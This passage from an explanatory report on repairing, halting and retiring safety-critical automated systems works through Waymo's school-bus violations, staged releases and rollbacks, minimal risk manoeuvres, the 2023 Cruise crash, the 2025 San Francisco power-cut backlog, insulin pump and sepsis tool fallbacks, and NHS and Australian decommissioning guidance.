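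| Stopped, asked for help and drove on | The remote assistant gave a wrong answer | No |

The causes in the second and third rows are guesses, and Waymo's November release also contained other improvements around school buses that may have helped. But the table supports the objection in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the many videos in which the car never visibly slowed.

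The counts also support this. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by 14 November. At least seven of Austin's violations therefore happened before 25 September, had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count. Atlanta's schools reported nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

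Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* explains why it matters when Waymo's cars started passing school buses. If they had been doing it all along, either Waymo's monitoring had missed it or Waymo had not acted. If the behaviour was new, validation had failed to catch it, and millions of miles driven on older software were little evidence of how the new version would treat a school bus.

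### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model has seen too few cases of some kind | Cases that the old model got right |
| Fixed rule | People can state exactly what the system should do | Situations in which the rule is wrong |
| Changed threshold | The system misses too much or raises too many alarms | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other |
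| New map or code list | The fault is tied to known places or data codes | The list goes out of date |
| New procedure for people | Reviewers, assistants or operators make the error | Work slows down, and people may skip the extra step |

Retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses something it had learned. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model may forget rare conditions or particular groups of patients. Suppose retraining raises accuracy from 90% to 92% for most patients but lowers it from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up 5% of them. Overall accuracy rises to 90.9%, so the new model looks better. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old cases into the new training data, limiting how much the model's internal values can change, or freezing some of them. They still need to test each important group separately.

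A fixed rule is easier to inspect, but it also applies in situations that the people who wrote it did not consider. A car that must never move while a school bus's stop arm is out would stay put even if the bus had broken down and a police officer was waving the car past.

Changing a threshold is quick, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Suppose the chest-scan tool now catches 16 of the 20 cancers that a hospital sees each week. A lower threshold might catch 18 but raise the number of marked scans from 160 to 260. Radiologists would then look at 50 more marked scans for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time they have and how many healthy patients would undergo further tests.

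For the remote-assistance error, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus. If each assistant wrongly answers "No" once in 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller because both assistants would see the same video, and a blurred stop arm could mislead them both. The delay would do little harm, since a car facing an extended stop arm has to wait anyway.

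### Testing and releasing the repair

A *regression test* checks that a new version of the software still handles cases that an earlier version handled correctly. Engineers should permanently add every investigated incident to the test set, along with variations such as rain, low sun and a wider road. Without these variations, the software may learn to handle one street in Austin but few other situations.

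A repaired system can score higher overall and still fail tests that the old version passed. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one passes 9,930. The new version may have fixed 80 scenes and broken 50. Engineers need to look at each of those 50, because one may involve a child in the road. If the system's outputs vary, they also have to run each scene several times. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave different answers to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them months later. Without repeated runs on the same day, nobody can tell how much of that difference was ordinary variation and how much came from updates.

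The next step is to run the new version alongside the old one on live inputs without using its outputs, which is often called *shadow mode*. A hospital that processes 2,000 scans a week might find that the two versions disagree on 3% of them, which leaves 60 scans for a radiologist to check. The comparison cannot reveal cancers that both versions miss. It also works less well for driving, because other road users react only to the version in control.

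The parking-lot session in Austin was useful for collecting data on different buses and lights, but it was too small to show that a rare fault was gone. Even if the two cars had approached the buses 200 times without an error, that would have excluded only failure rates above 1.5%, by the rule of three.

The provider then releases the new version in stages, starting with a small part of the fleet. Each stage needs a minimum number of relevant encounters as well as a minimum time. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 loading school buses a week and the old software fails at one in 2,000. A tenth of the fleet would meet 300 buses a week, so even the faulty version would usually get through the week without a violation. Ruling out the old failure rate takes 6,000 encounters without a violation, which would take a tenth of the fleet 20 weeks and the whole fleet two weeks. A short early stage can therefore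 catch only frequent new faults, such as braking for every parked bus.

A staged release also lets engineers compare the two versions on the same streets in the same week, so that holidays and weather affect both. They should choose at random which cars get the update first. The drawback in an urgent repair is that the cars waiting for the update still have the fault. Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet, and its recall report does not list which version the car was running in each violation during that period, which would be the most useful fact about each one.

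**Rollback.** Before the release starts, the provider should decide which results will stop it and return the cars to the old version. Staff need to practise the rollback beforehand, because the new version may store data in a form that the old one cannot read. Rolling back a safety repair brings back the original fault, so the provider must also reinstate the restriction that contained it. The provider should keep an urgent repair separate from other changes where it can. Waymo's hotfix came with further changes to behaviour around school buses, which makes it harder to tell which of them helped.

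### Agreeing changes to medical devices in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device may need the FDA's permission before it changes a model, which can delay a retraining that would help patients. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can obtain permission for specified future changes when the FDA first reviews the device. The agency's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

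- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, in enough detail to test, and whether it will apply to every device or differ between hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** the data for training and testing, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will distribute the update and inform users.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks.

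For the chest-scan tool, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners of the same general type. The retrained version would have to find at least 90% of 500 cancers that engineers had kept out of training, and at least 85% of those imaged by each scanner model. If it fell short, the maker could not release it under the plan. The maker also has to protect those 500 cases from overuse, because if engineers keep adjusting the tool until it passes, the test no longer measures how well it handles new patients.

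The plan covers only the changes it describes, and the device must keep its intended use. For a device cleared through the 510(k) route, the maker needs a new submission for any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. An example is letting a tool that marks scans for a radiologist report normal scans by itself. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

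A maker cannot describe the repair of a fault that nobody has foreseen, so plans are better suited to routine retraining than to emergencies. A repair that only returns the device to its cleared specification generally needs no new 510(k), but the maker must document why. If the repair goes further, for example by adding a new kind of input, the maker may have to restrict the device while the FDA reviews the change.

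### Whether the school-bus repair worked

The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault occurred over about seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. Suppose Waymo had found no new citations in the two weeks after it finished the rollout. If the repair had made no difference, it would have expected about 3.4. When events occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the expected number. Here that is e⁻³·⁴, or about 3%, so two weeks without a citation would look like good evidence that the repair had worked.

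Small changes in the assumptions spoil this inference:

| Situation | Expected citations in two weeks | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3.4 | 3% |
| No improvement, but schools close for one week | 1.7 | 18% |
| No improvement, but the cars meet 40% fewer buses | 2.0 | 13% |
| The repair prevents half of the violations | 1.7 | 18% |
| The repair is perfect, but a second cause produces 0.4 a week | 0.8 | 45% |

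The two weeks after 17 November 2025 included Thanksgiving, when US schools close for part or all of the week, so the second row is closer to what Waymo would have faced. Counting violations per encounter with a loading bus corrects for holidays and mileage, but not for violations that have a second cause. In the last row, there is a 55% chance of at least one citation even though the repair is perfect, so a team that looked only at the total could wrongly reject the repair. Engineers have to establish the cause of each new event and count the events from each cause separately.

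Late reports can also make a repair look better than it is. Austin's lawyers learned between 18 and 20 November of three more violations, the latest of which had happened on 14 November. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the number of events would probably fall somewhat afterwards even if they did nothing.

Two weeks is too short to show that a repair has nearly eliminated the problem. Waymo would need about 18 school weeks (3/0.17) without a citation to show with 95% confidence that citations had fallen by at least 90%, to 0.17 a week.

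Austin's records allow a rough check over a longer period. Before the repair, the district recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week. Between 18 November and 14 January, it recorded five or six, depending on when the 20th violation took place. If the schools closed for Thanksgiving week and for two weeks in winter, this period had about five school weeks, and the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations. If the rate had not changed, there would still be a 38% chance of six or fewer. These figures provide little evidence that the November update reduced violations, but they don't rule out a moderate improvement.

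If the violation on 14 January was the 25th, the district recorded no more until at least early March. At the earlier rate, the chance of seven school weeks without a violation would be about one in 36,000. Something had clearly improved by then, but the cause may have been later software, new instructions for remote assistants or a change in where the cars drove. Another violation on 25 March showed that the problem remained.

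NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the repair but has kept the number confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Most of Austin's tickets came before the repair, so NHTSA must also have counted incidents from other places or from Waymo's own records.

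The fact that most incidents came after the repair does not prove that the repair failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the repair was complete, and about 35 more school weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the agency counted incidents over that whole time, even a repair that prevented 70% of later incidents would leave slightly more after it than before. But Waymo told the public in December 2025 that the update was sufficient, and incidents continued for months.

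Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses. If Waymo is also right that it has received no citations since March, its cars had gone about 20 school weeks without one by early November. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of Austin's original rate. This is much stronger evidence than two clean weeks, at least for Austin, which has cameras on all 519 buses. Many other districts depend on a driver or passer-by to report a car.

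Waymo has also said that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. Its safety chief said in January that they safely navigated "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That figure is national, so it can't be used to calculate a violation rate for Austin. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. He doesn't adjust for how far each car drives. A Waymo car covers about 650 miles a week, perhaps three times as much as a private car, and adjusting for that would reduce the difference from twelvefold to about fourfold.

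The district's police also said that about 98% of drivers who got one ticket that semester did not get a second. Waymo's cars share the same software, so a fault that remains after the first ticket can recur in any of them. Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers would require the number of violations per encounter for both. Judging the repair would also require Waymo's rate for each software version and each cause. NHTSA asked Waymo for most of this data in December 2025 but has not published the results.

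## Stopping a running system safely

A system in use may have to stop within seconds, before engineers have found the fault or tested a repair. Switching it off is safe only if nothing depends on its next action. When a chest-scan tool stops, the radiologist still has the image. But a car travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres in the first second without a driver, and an air taxi must keep flying until it can land.

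Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can simply stop, and *fail-operational* if it must keep working, perhaps in a reduced form, until someone or something takes over. The same machine can be either, as when a robotaxi can shut down at once at the kerb but must keep steering and braking in the middle lane of a freeway. A useful question is how long people would stay safe if the system did nothing, which is perhaps hours for the scan tool, an hour or so for an insulin pump, and about a second for the car.

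### What counts as a safe stop

A vehicle that cannot finish its trip should end up in a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The movement to reach it is called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, a term that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also uses. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

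The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop. Under J3016, a Level 4 car may stop in its lane, leave traffic before stopping or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where the car is. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed UN guidance also allows the vehicle to stop in a traffic lane, on a shoulder or in a parking space, but it should be fully stopped with its parking brake on.

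According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN drafters have replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of their text. The new term is less reassuring but more accurate, because a car stopped in a fast lane is not at minimal risk.

A failure can also leave the driving system unable to perform any manoeuvre. For this case, SAE International describes a *failure mitigation strategy*, a separate vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. That function needs its own power and its own access to the brakes, or the same failure could disable it too.

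### From the trigger to recovery

A safe stop has six steps, whether the system drives a car or advises a nurse. The table gives a typical example of each.

| Step | Driverless car | Automated insulin pump | Hospital sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The main computer fails | The glucose sensor stops sending readings | The laboratory data feed stops |
| Choice of fallback | Backup computer; stop in lane or pull over | A fixed rate of insulin | Nurses check patients by hand |
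| Transfer of control | The backup takes over steering and brakes | The pump ignores the algorithm | A senior nurse assigns the checks |
| Stable state | Parked, with the brake on | Steady delivery at a cautious rate | Every patient has a named nurse |
| Confirmation | Staff see that the car is stationary and what is around it | The user acknowledges the change | Nurses report completed checks |
| Recovery | An inspection, then a tow or a restart | A new sensor and a blood test | A restart, then fresh scores for all patients |

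A runtime monitor or a person can trigger the transfer to a fallback. The provider should rank the fallbacks before release, according to which parts of the system might still work, because there is no time to debate them during a failure. Exactly one controller must be in charge during the transfer. If the main computer has only frozen for a moment, it could resume and send steering commands that conflict with the backup's, so the switch has to lock it out.

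Sending a stop command does not prove that the system has stopped. A provider that tells 500 cars to park needs a list of those that have not parked, and someone to deal with them. Restarting also needs separate approval, since the fault that caused the stop may still be there.

### When a simpler controller takes over

Engineers cannot fully verify most learned controllers, but they can pair one with a simple, verified controller. Torens and colleagues describe how the aviation standard ASTM F3269 does this. A safety monitor compares the learned component's outputs with preset limits. If an output goes beyond a limit, a switch gives control to a *recovery function*. In one experimental system, a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. When the monitor detects degraded performance, it switches to another network or to a conventional controller.

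The switch must happen while the recovery function can still succeed. Suppose a car's recovery function can only brake, and there is a stationary obstacle ahead. It has to take over before the distance to the obstacle falls below:

d = v × t + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed, t the delay in checking and switching, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. At 29 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 s, braking at 5 m/s² and a margin of 5 m, the distance is 8.7 + 84.1 + 5, or about 98 m. If the system switches to the recovery function at 80 m instead, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s (41 km/h), even though the function works perfectly.

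A gentler recovery function has to take over earlier. At 3 m/s², the distance rises to 154 m, and the monitor will more often interrupt the learned controller in situations the controller would have handled. Much of the design work goes into making the recovery function strong enough that it seldom has to act early.

For the air taxi that Torens and colleagues studied, the recovery action is to abort the landing and perhaps fly to another pad. Suppose the aircraft descends at 3 m/s, takes one second to respond and can slow its descent by 1 m/s². It will descend another 7.5 metres before it stops. To stay five metres above a person two metres tall, it must abort at a height of 14.5 metres or more. It also needs enough charge to reach the other pad, so the monitor has to check the battery before the descent begins.

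The recovery function depends on accurate information. Sena Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors often assume the system perceives its surroundings correctly. A verified braking controller will not brake for a pedestrian the camera software has missed. A backup sensor helps if the first one is broken, but it may not help if the model fails to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. Sena Ferreira and colleagues advise against recovery actions that rely on better output from the model when it encounters objects it was never trained on.

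Deciding when to return to a learned controller is harder than deciding when to leave it, because one alarm is enough reason to leave, but the end of an alarm is only weak evidence that its cause has gone. If a car switches to its backup controller when visibility drops below 100 metres and switches back as soon as it exceeds 100, patchy fog could make it change controllers every few seconds. Engineers prevent this by setting a stricter condition for return, such as requiring that visibility stays above 130 metres for a minute.

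The learned controller may also have outdated information about the traffic after a period without control of the car, or the recovery function may have left the car in a position that was rare in training. Before switching back, the system should run the learned controller in shadow mode and compare its commands with those of the recovery function, because an immediate switch could jerk the steering if the two differ greatly. After a serious fault, it is safest to keep using the simple controller until the vehicle has stopped and a person has checked it.

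### The stopping budget

A *stopping budget* adds up the distance and time a vehicle needs to stop. At a speed v, with a detection time t and a deceleration a:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

time = t + v / a

At 29 m/s, detection in 0.5 s uses up 14.5 metres. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes another 140 metres and 9.7 seconds.

| Detection time | Braking | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 155 m | 10.2 s |
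| 2 s | 3 m/s² | 198 m | 11.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 99 m | 6.3 s |

To stop gently for a stationary obstacle, the car therefore has to recognise it reliably from at least 155 metres away. If its sensors can do this from only 100 metres, it needs to brake at about 5 m/s². The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, sets the threshold for "imminent collision risk" at that level of braking. The car would be at or near this threshold whenever it met stopped traffic. To brake gently instead, it would have to drive no faster than 23 m/s (83 km/h). In fog that cut the range to 60 metres, the limit would be 17.5 m/s (63 km/h).

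The ten-second budget also applies when the car itself has failed, so the car must still be able to steer, brake and watch for other vehicles during that time. SAE International gives examples of a car that reaches a minimal risk condition on backup power and another that does so with a spare computing module. At least one adequate sensor also has to keep working, because the car can't follow a curve for 155 metres using only its last image of the road.

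Pulling over takes much longer. Suppose the car is in the middle lane and spends ten seconds finding a gap, five seconds moving into the slow lane and another five moving onto the shoulder. If it brakes only once it is on the shoulder, it travels about 735 metres in 30 seconds before stopping. It also needs working side and rear sensors, and a shoulder that is wide enough and empty.

Stopping in the lane takes less time than pulling over but leaves other people at risk for longer. If a car stands for ten minutes in a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 250 vehicles will come up behind it. If one approaching driver in 100,000 fails to avoid it, the chance of a crash is about 0.25%. Pulling over is safer if the extra 20 seconds of driving carry a lower risk than that. They probably do if one computer has failed and the car has a good backup, but they may not if the car has lost its right-hand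 sensors.

The car has to reconsider where to stop as conditions change. The UN regulation lists the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible stopping areas. A standard from ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, distinguishes stopping in a traffic lane from stopping on the road shoulder, and covers changing from one to the other during the manoeuvre. For example, a car heading for the shoulder may need to stop in a lane instead if it detects a cyclist there.

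### Handing control to a person

A person can be a good fallback if they have time to understand the situation. *UN Regulation No. 157* calls a car's request that the driver take over a *transition demand*. The car may issue one before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or after an unplanned one, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck. When the demand begins, the car must suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. It must also run the wipers, lights and demister as needed so that the driver can see the road.

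The driver may be reading or dozing, so the alert should combine sound or vibration with a visual message, become stronger if there is no response, and tell the driver what to do. A driver who does not respond gets at least ten seconds before the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless a severe failure requires one sooner. At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The system must keep driving competently throughout, so a transition demand is of no use if the system has already lost control.

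Drivers usually take over from automated driving within a few seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover.

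An average response time is a poor basis for a safety limit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6 seconds for those reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, during which a car at 29 m/s travels 745 metres. The slow drivers might have responded faster in an emergency, but a system that waits for a person still has to be safe if the person never responds.

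Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are driving well. *"Take over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds before a hazard. Drivers given the shorter warning acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. Measuring only the first response would therefore make a handover look much safer than it is.

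These results probably overstate how attentive owners are on the road, because volunteers in a simulator know something is likely to happen, while an owner may have driven for months without an alert. However, people may also take more care when the danger is real.

Even trained professionals can struggle to take over from an automated system. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly with unreliable instruments and no understanding of why they were unreliable. The pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

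### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise said the collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The programmed response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane, but the vehicle should have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

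The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for a review that Cruise commissioned, and found that a side camera had the woman's lower legs in view after the impact. The software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. When the car began to move, the software had no record of a person beneath it and treated the lack of a detection as clear space.

The car had already come to a stable stop, and it caused further injuries by moving again to find a better place to stop. Pulling over is usually attractive because it takes a car out of fast traffic. After a collision, however, moving may kill someone under the car, while the harm from waiting may be a street blocked for some minutes. Unless the car can establish that nobody is underneath or beside it, it should stay still until a person has checked.

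EU rules partly reflect this. According to a summary by DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, an automated car must be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a crash, and may resume operation only once an on-board or remote operator has approved. The approval is a useful safeguard, but it comes after the manoeuvre, and in the Cruise crash the manoeuvre caused the damage. Such a rule is safe only if staying stopped counts as a valid manoeuvre.

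Under the 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation, an operator may ask a stationary car to move to a better place nearby after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but at no more than 6 km/h. The Cruise car reached about twice that speed. A low limit reduces the harm from a wrong decision, but a car moving at 6 km/h would still cover those 6 metres in under four seconds, so the operator needs to see the ground around the car before giving the instruction.

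The industry body SAE International (2025) has since published a best-practice guide on how a driverless vehicle should make decisions immediately after a crash and how developers should evaluate those decisions.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak and described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

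Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how the company's cars responded on a day when traffic signals went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

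Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays. A simple calculation shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request on average, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the average waits are:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait |
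|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 4 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 50 seconds |
| 24 | 120% | Grows for as long as the spike lasts |

At 24 requests a minute, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. Even if demand then falls back to 15 a minute, the backlog takes another 24 minutes to clear. Adding a few staff to the normal rota does little to prevent this, because one power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

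The real delays may have had other causes. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car without a connection can't receive remote help, however many staff are on duty. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor sorting of requests could make delays spiral. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the system treats each car separately, an assistant may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does. Requests from cars that block a junction or a fire engine should go first.

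Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is a persuasive description of Waymo's decision to keep operating. However, the need for confirmation was part of the design, which lacked a safe default for a car that gets no answer. Waymo acknowledged that it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was adapting them to its larger fleet.

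People disagree about whether the stalled cars had reached a minimal risk condition. Smith says a system that merely pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. He wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for the condition. J3016 currently defines the condition in terms of crash risk, and a stop in the lane can qualify. A stopped car that delays an ambulance may therefore meet the definition while putting a patient's life at risk.

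The new UN rules may not bring such stops to regulators' attention either. SAE noted in an April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers have to report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition, but not when it reaches it in an unsafe place. A regulator who wants to know how often driverless cars block streets would have to request that data separately.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the signals are out. Fewer requests for confirmation will shorten the queue, but the cars will also cross more junctions without it. The company should compare close calls at dark signals with and without confirmation. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed a need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance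 Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

A regulator could start by requiring two tests of a self-driving fleet. In the first, a tenth of the cars would request help within the same five minutes. In the second, every car would lose its connection. In both tests, each car would have to clear the junction or park out of the way without receiving a response. An earthquake could cause both conditions at once, while fire engines and ambulances need the same streets.

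### An insulin pump that leaves automatic mode

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and adjusts a pump. Insulin already delivered keeps working for hours after the pump stops. Suppose a user's glucose is 120 mg/dL, and the insulin still active in the body will lower it by 50. Even if the pump stops now, glucose will fall to 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. If the pump stays off, a person with type 1 diabetes can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

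The pump therefore needs a middle state. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G has one called *safe basal*. When the algorithm lacks reliable sensor readings, the pump delivers insulin at a steady rate, based on the user's insulin history and chosen to keep the risk of low glucose small. This can last up to four hours before the pump returns to manual mode, where it follows rates programmed by the user and a doctor.

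The user has four hours to take over, compared with a driver's ten seconds, but may be asleep. The alarm has to wake them, and the fixed rate has to be tolerable if it doesn't. The user also needs to know how much insulin is still active. In the example above, someone who saw only the reading of 120 might take another unit. That would lower their glucose by a further 50 mg/dL, so they would be heading for a level of 20, which can be fatal. A handover should therefore include the system's recent actions as well as its last measurement.

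Returning to automatic mode may require a fingertip blood test, which guards against restarting the algorithm with the faulty readings that made it stop.

### A hospital tool that fails during a shift

A sepsis tool can usually stop without doing anything dangerous itself, but patients are at risk if nobody notices that it has stopped. Suppose the tool normally sends an average of one alert an hour across a hospital with 300 patients, and its data feed fails at 2 a.m. By 6 a.m., it would normally have sent about four alerts, and the chance of a working tool sending none is about 2%. On a ward that averages half an alert in that time, the chance is 61%, so the nurses there have little reason to suspect a fault.

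The software should send a test message every minute and raise an alarm when one fails to arrive. It should also remove old scores from the screen or clearly mark them as out of date. Otherwise a nurse may mistake a low score from 1:55 a.m. for a current one.

If manually checking a patient takes three minutes, one round of all 300 takes 15 hours of work, or almost four nurses for four hours. The hospital could begin with the 60 patients who had the highest scores before the failure, which would take three hours of work. This would miss patients who were well at 2 a.m. and then deteriorated, so the other 240 still need their routine checks on time.

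When the feed returns, the tool may send several hours of alerts at once, some for patients whom nurses have already treated. Staff should have the tool recalculate its scores from current data before it sends anything, and continue the manual checks until they have compared the new scores with the nurses' findings.

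## Taking a system out of service for good

*Withdrawal*, the permanent removal of a system from service, needs more preparation than a temporary suspension. For example, nurses who can cover for a failed sepsis tool for one night may not be able to do so every night. The time available to prepare depends on the reason for the withdrawal.

| Reason | Time available | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
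| Dangerous fault that nobody can repair | Hours or days | Staff switch to the fallback first and do the remaining work afterwards |
| Better replacement | Months, if the old system is still safe | The deployer chooses the date and can compare the two systems |
| Provider ends support | The notice period in the contract | The last date is fixed, whether or not a replacement is ready |
| Cost | Usually until the contract or budget year ends | Managers may be tempted to keep the system but stop paying for maintenance |
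| Provider's bankruptcy | Possibly none, if the system runs on the provider's servers | Only copies and plans made beforehand are of use |
| Legal order | Set by the order | The authority may also require the deployer to preserve evidence |

A deployer can also wait too long to retire a system. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), uses the term *legacy system* for an outdated or unsupported technology that is still in use. The MHRA's *Planning for managing legacy systems and decommissioning digital healthcare technologies* warns that when a developer stops supporting a product, it also stops monitoring it. Nobody then fixes bugs or responds to drift, and the hospital may take on the legal liability. Such a system can look cheap to keep because the budget no longer includes the monitoring that would show it getting worse.

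### NHS and Australian guidance

In England and Wales, hospitals assess the withdrawal of a system under section 7.4 of DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that use health IT. The standard calls for a clinical safety case for the removal, covering the replacement technology and the transfer of data. Australia's rules for government bodies are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025).

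| | NHS guidance | Australian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Best practice; NHS bodies must "have regard to" DCB0160 | Agencies "must" meet the criteria |
| Start of planning | Before purchase, with the supplier's help | In the decommissioning stage |
| Main concern | Harm to patients | Data breaches, unauthorised access and compliance |
| Evidence before removal | A clinical safety case | An analysis of effects on operations, users and legal duties |
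| Technical shutdown | Little detail beyond moving the data | Disable components, wipe storage, end cloud services |

The NHS approach is better suited to safety-critical systems. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies to identify dependencies, risks and alternatives. It does not require them to argue from evidence that the service will be safe without the system, which is understandable because the standard covers every kind of government AI. *Statement 40* has more complete instructions than the NHS approach for informing staff and users and for shutting down equipment, so a hospital would benefit from using both.

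The NHS rules are likely to become stricter. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that a change in the law allows future versions to be binding, and that the current ones do not deal adequately with AI. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. Neither the MHRA's guide nor the Australian criteria mention testing whether staff can still do the work without the system.

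### Seven steps

1. **Map who and what depends on the system.** Staff know which screens they use, but often not which programs read the same data. A sepsis score may also feed a bed-planning program and a monthly report, so the team should search the access logs as well as ask people.
2. **Test the fallback at full workload.** In the earlier example, one round of manual checks on 300 patients took 15 hours of work, so a round every four hours takes 90 hours a day. A trial on one ward of 30 patients takes only nine hours, which the ward could cover by borrowing staff. Its success would prove little about the whole hospital.
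3. **Run the old and new systems side by side where possible.** The new system can start in shadow mode, with reviewers looking at every case that the old system caught and the new one missed.
4. **Set a last date,** give users notice of it, and name the one person who can postpone it. Without a date, both systems tend to stay in use, and staff have to guess which to trust when they disagree.
5. **Remove access and automatic links,** including user accounts, buttons in other programs and scheduled data transfers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, an Australian addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, also requires agencies to shut down each agent's processes and remove its memory and tools.
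6. **Keep the records needed for later claims.** A patient may sue years later over a missed warning. NHS England's *Data Migration* requires patient records and audit trails to be readable without the old system. For a learned system, the hospital should also keep everything that an investigator would need to rerun the model.
7. **Check that nothing still uses the outputs.** The team can block them while leaving the software installed, and log every request for a score. A forgotten program might read a missing score as zero and list a very sick patient as low-risk.

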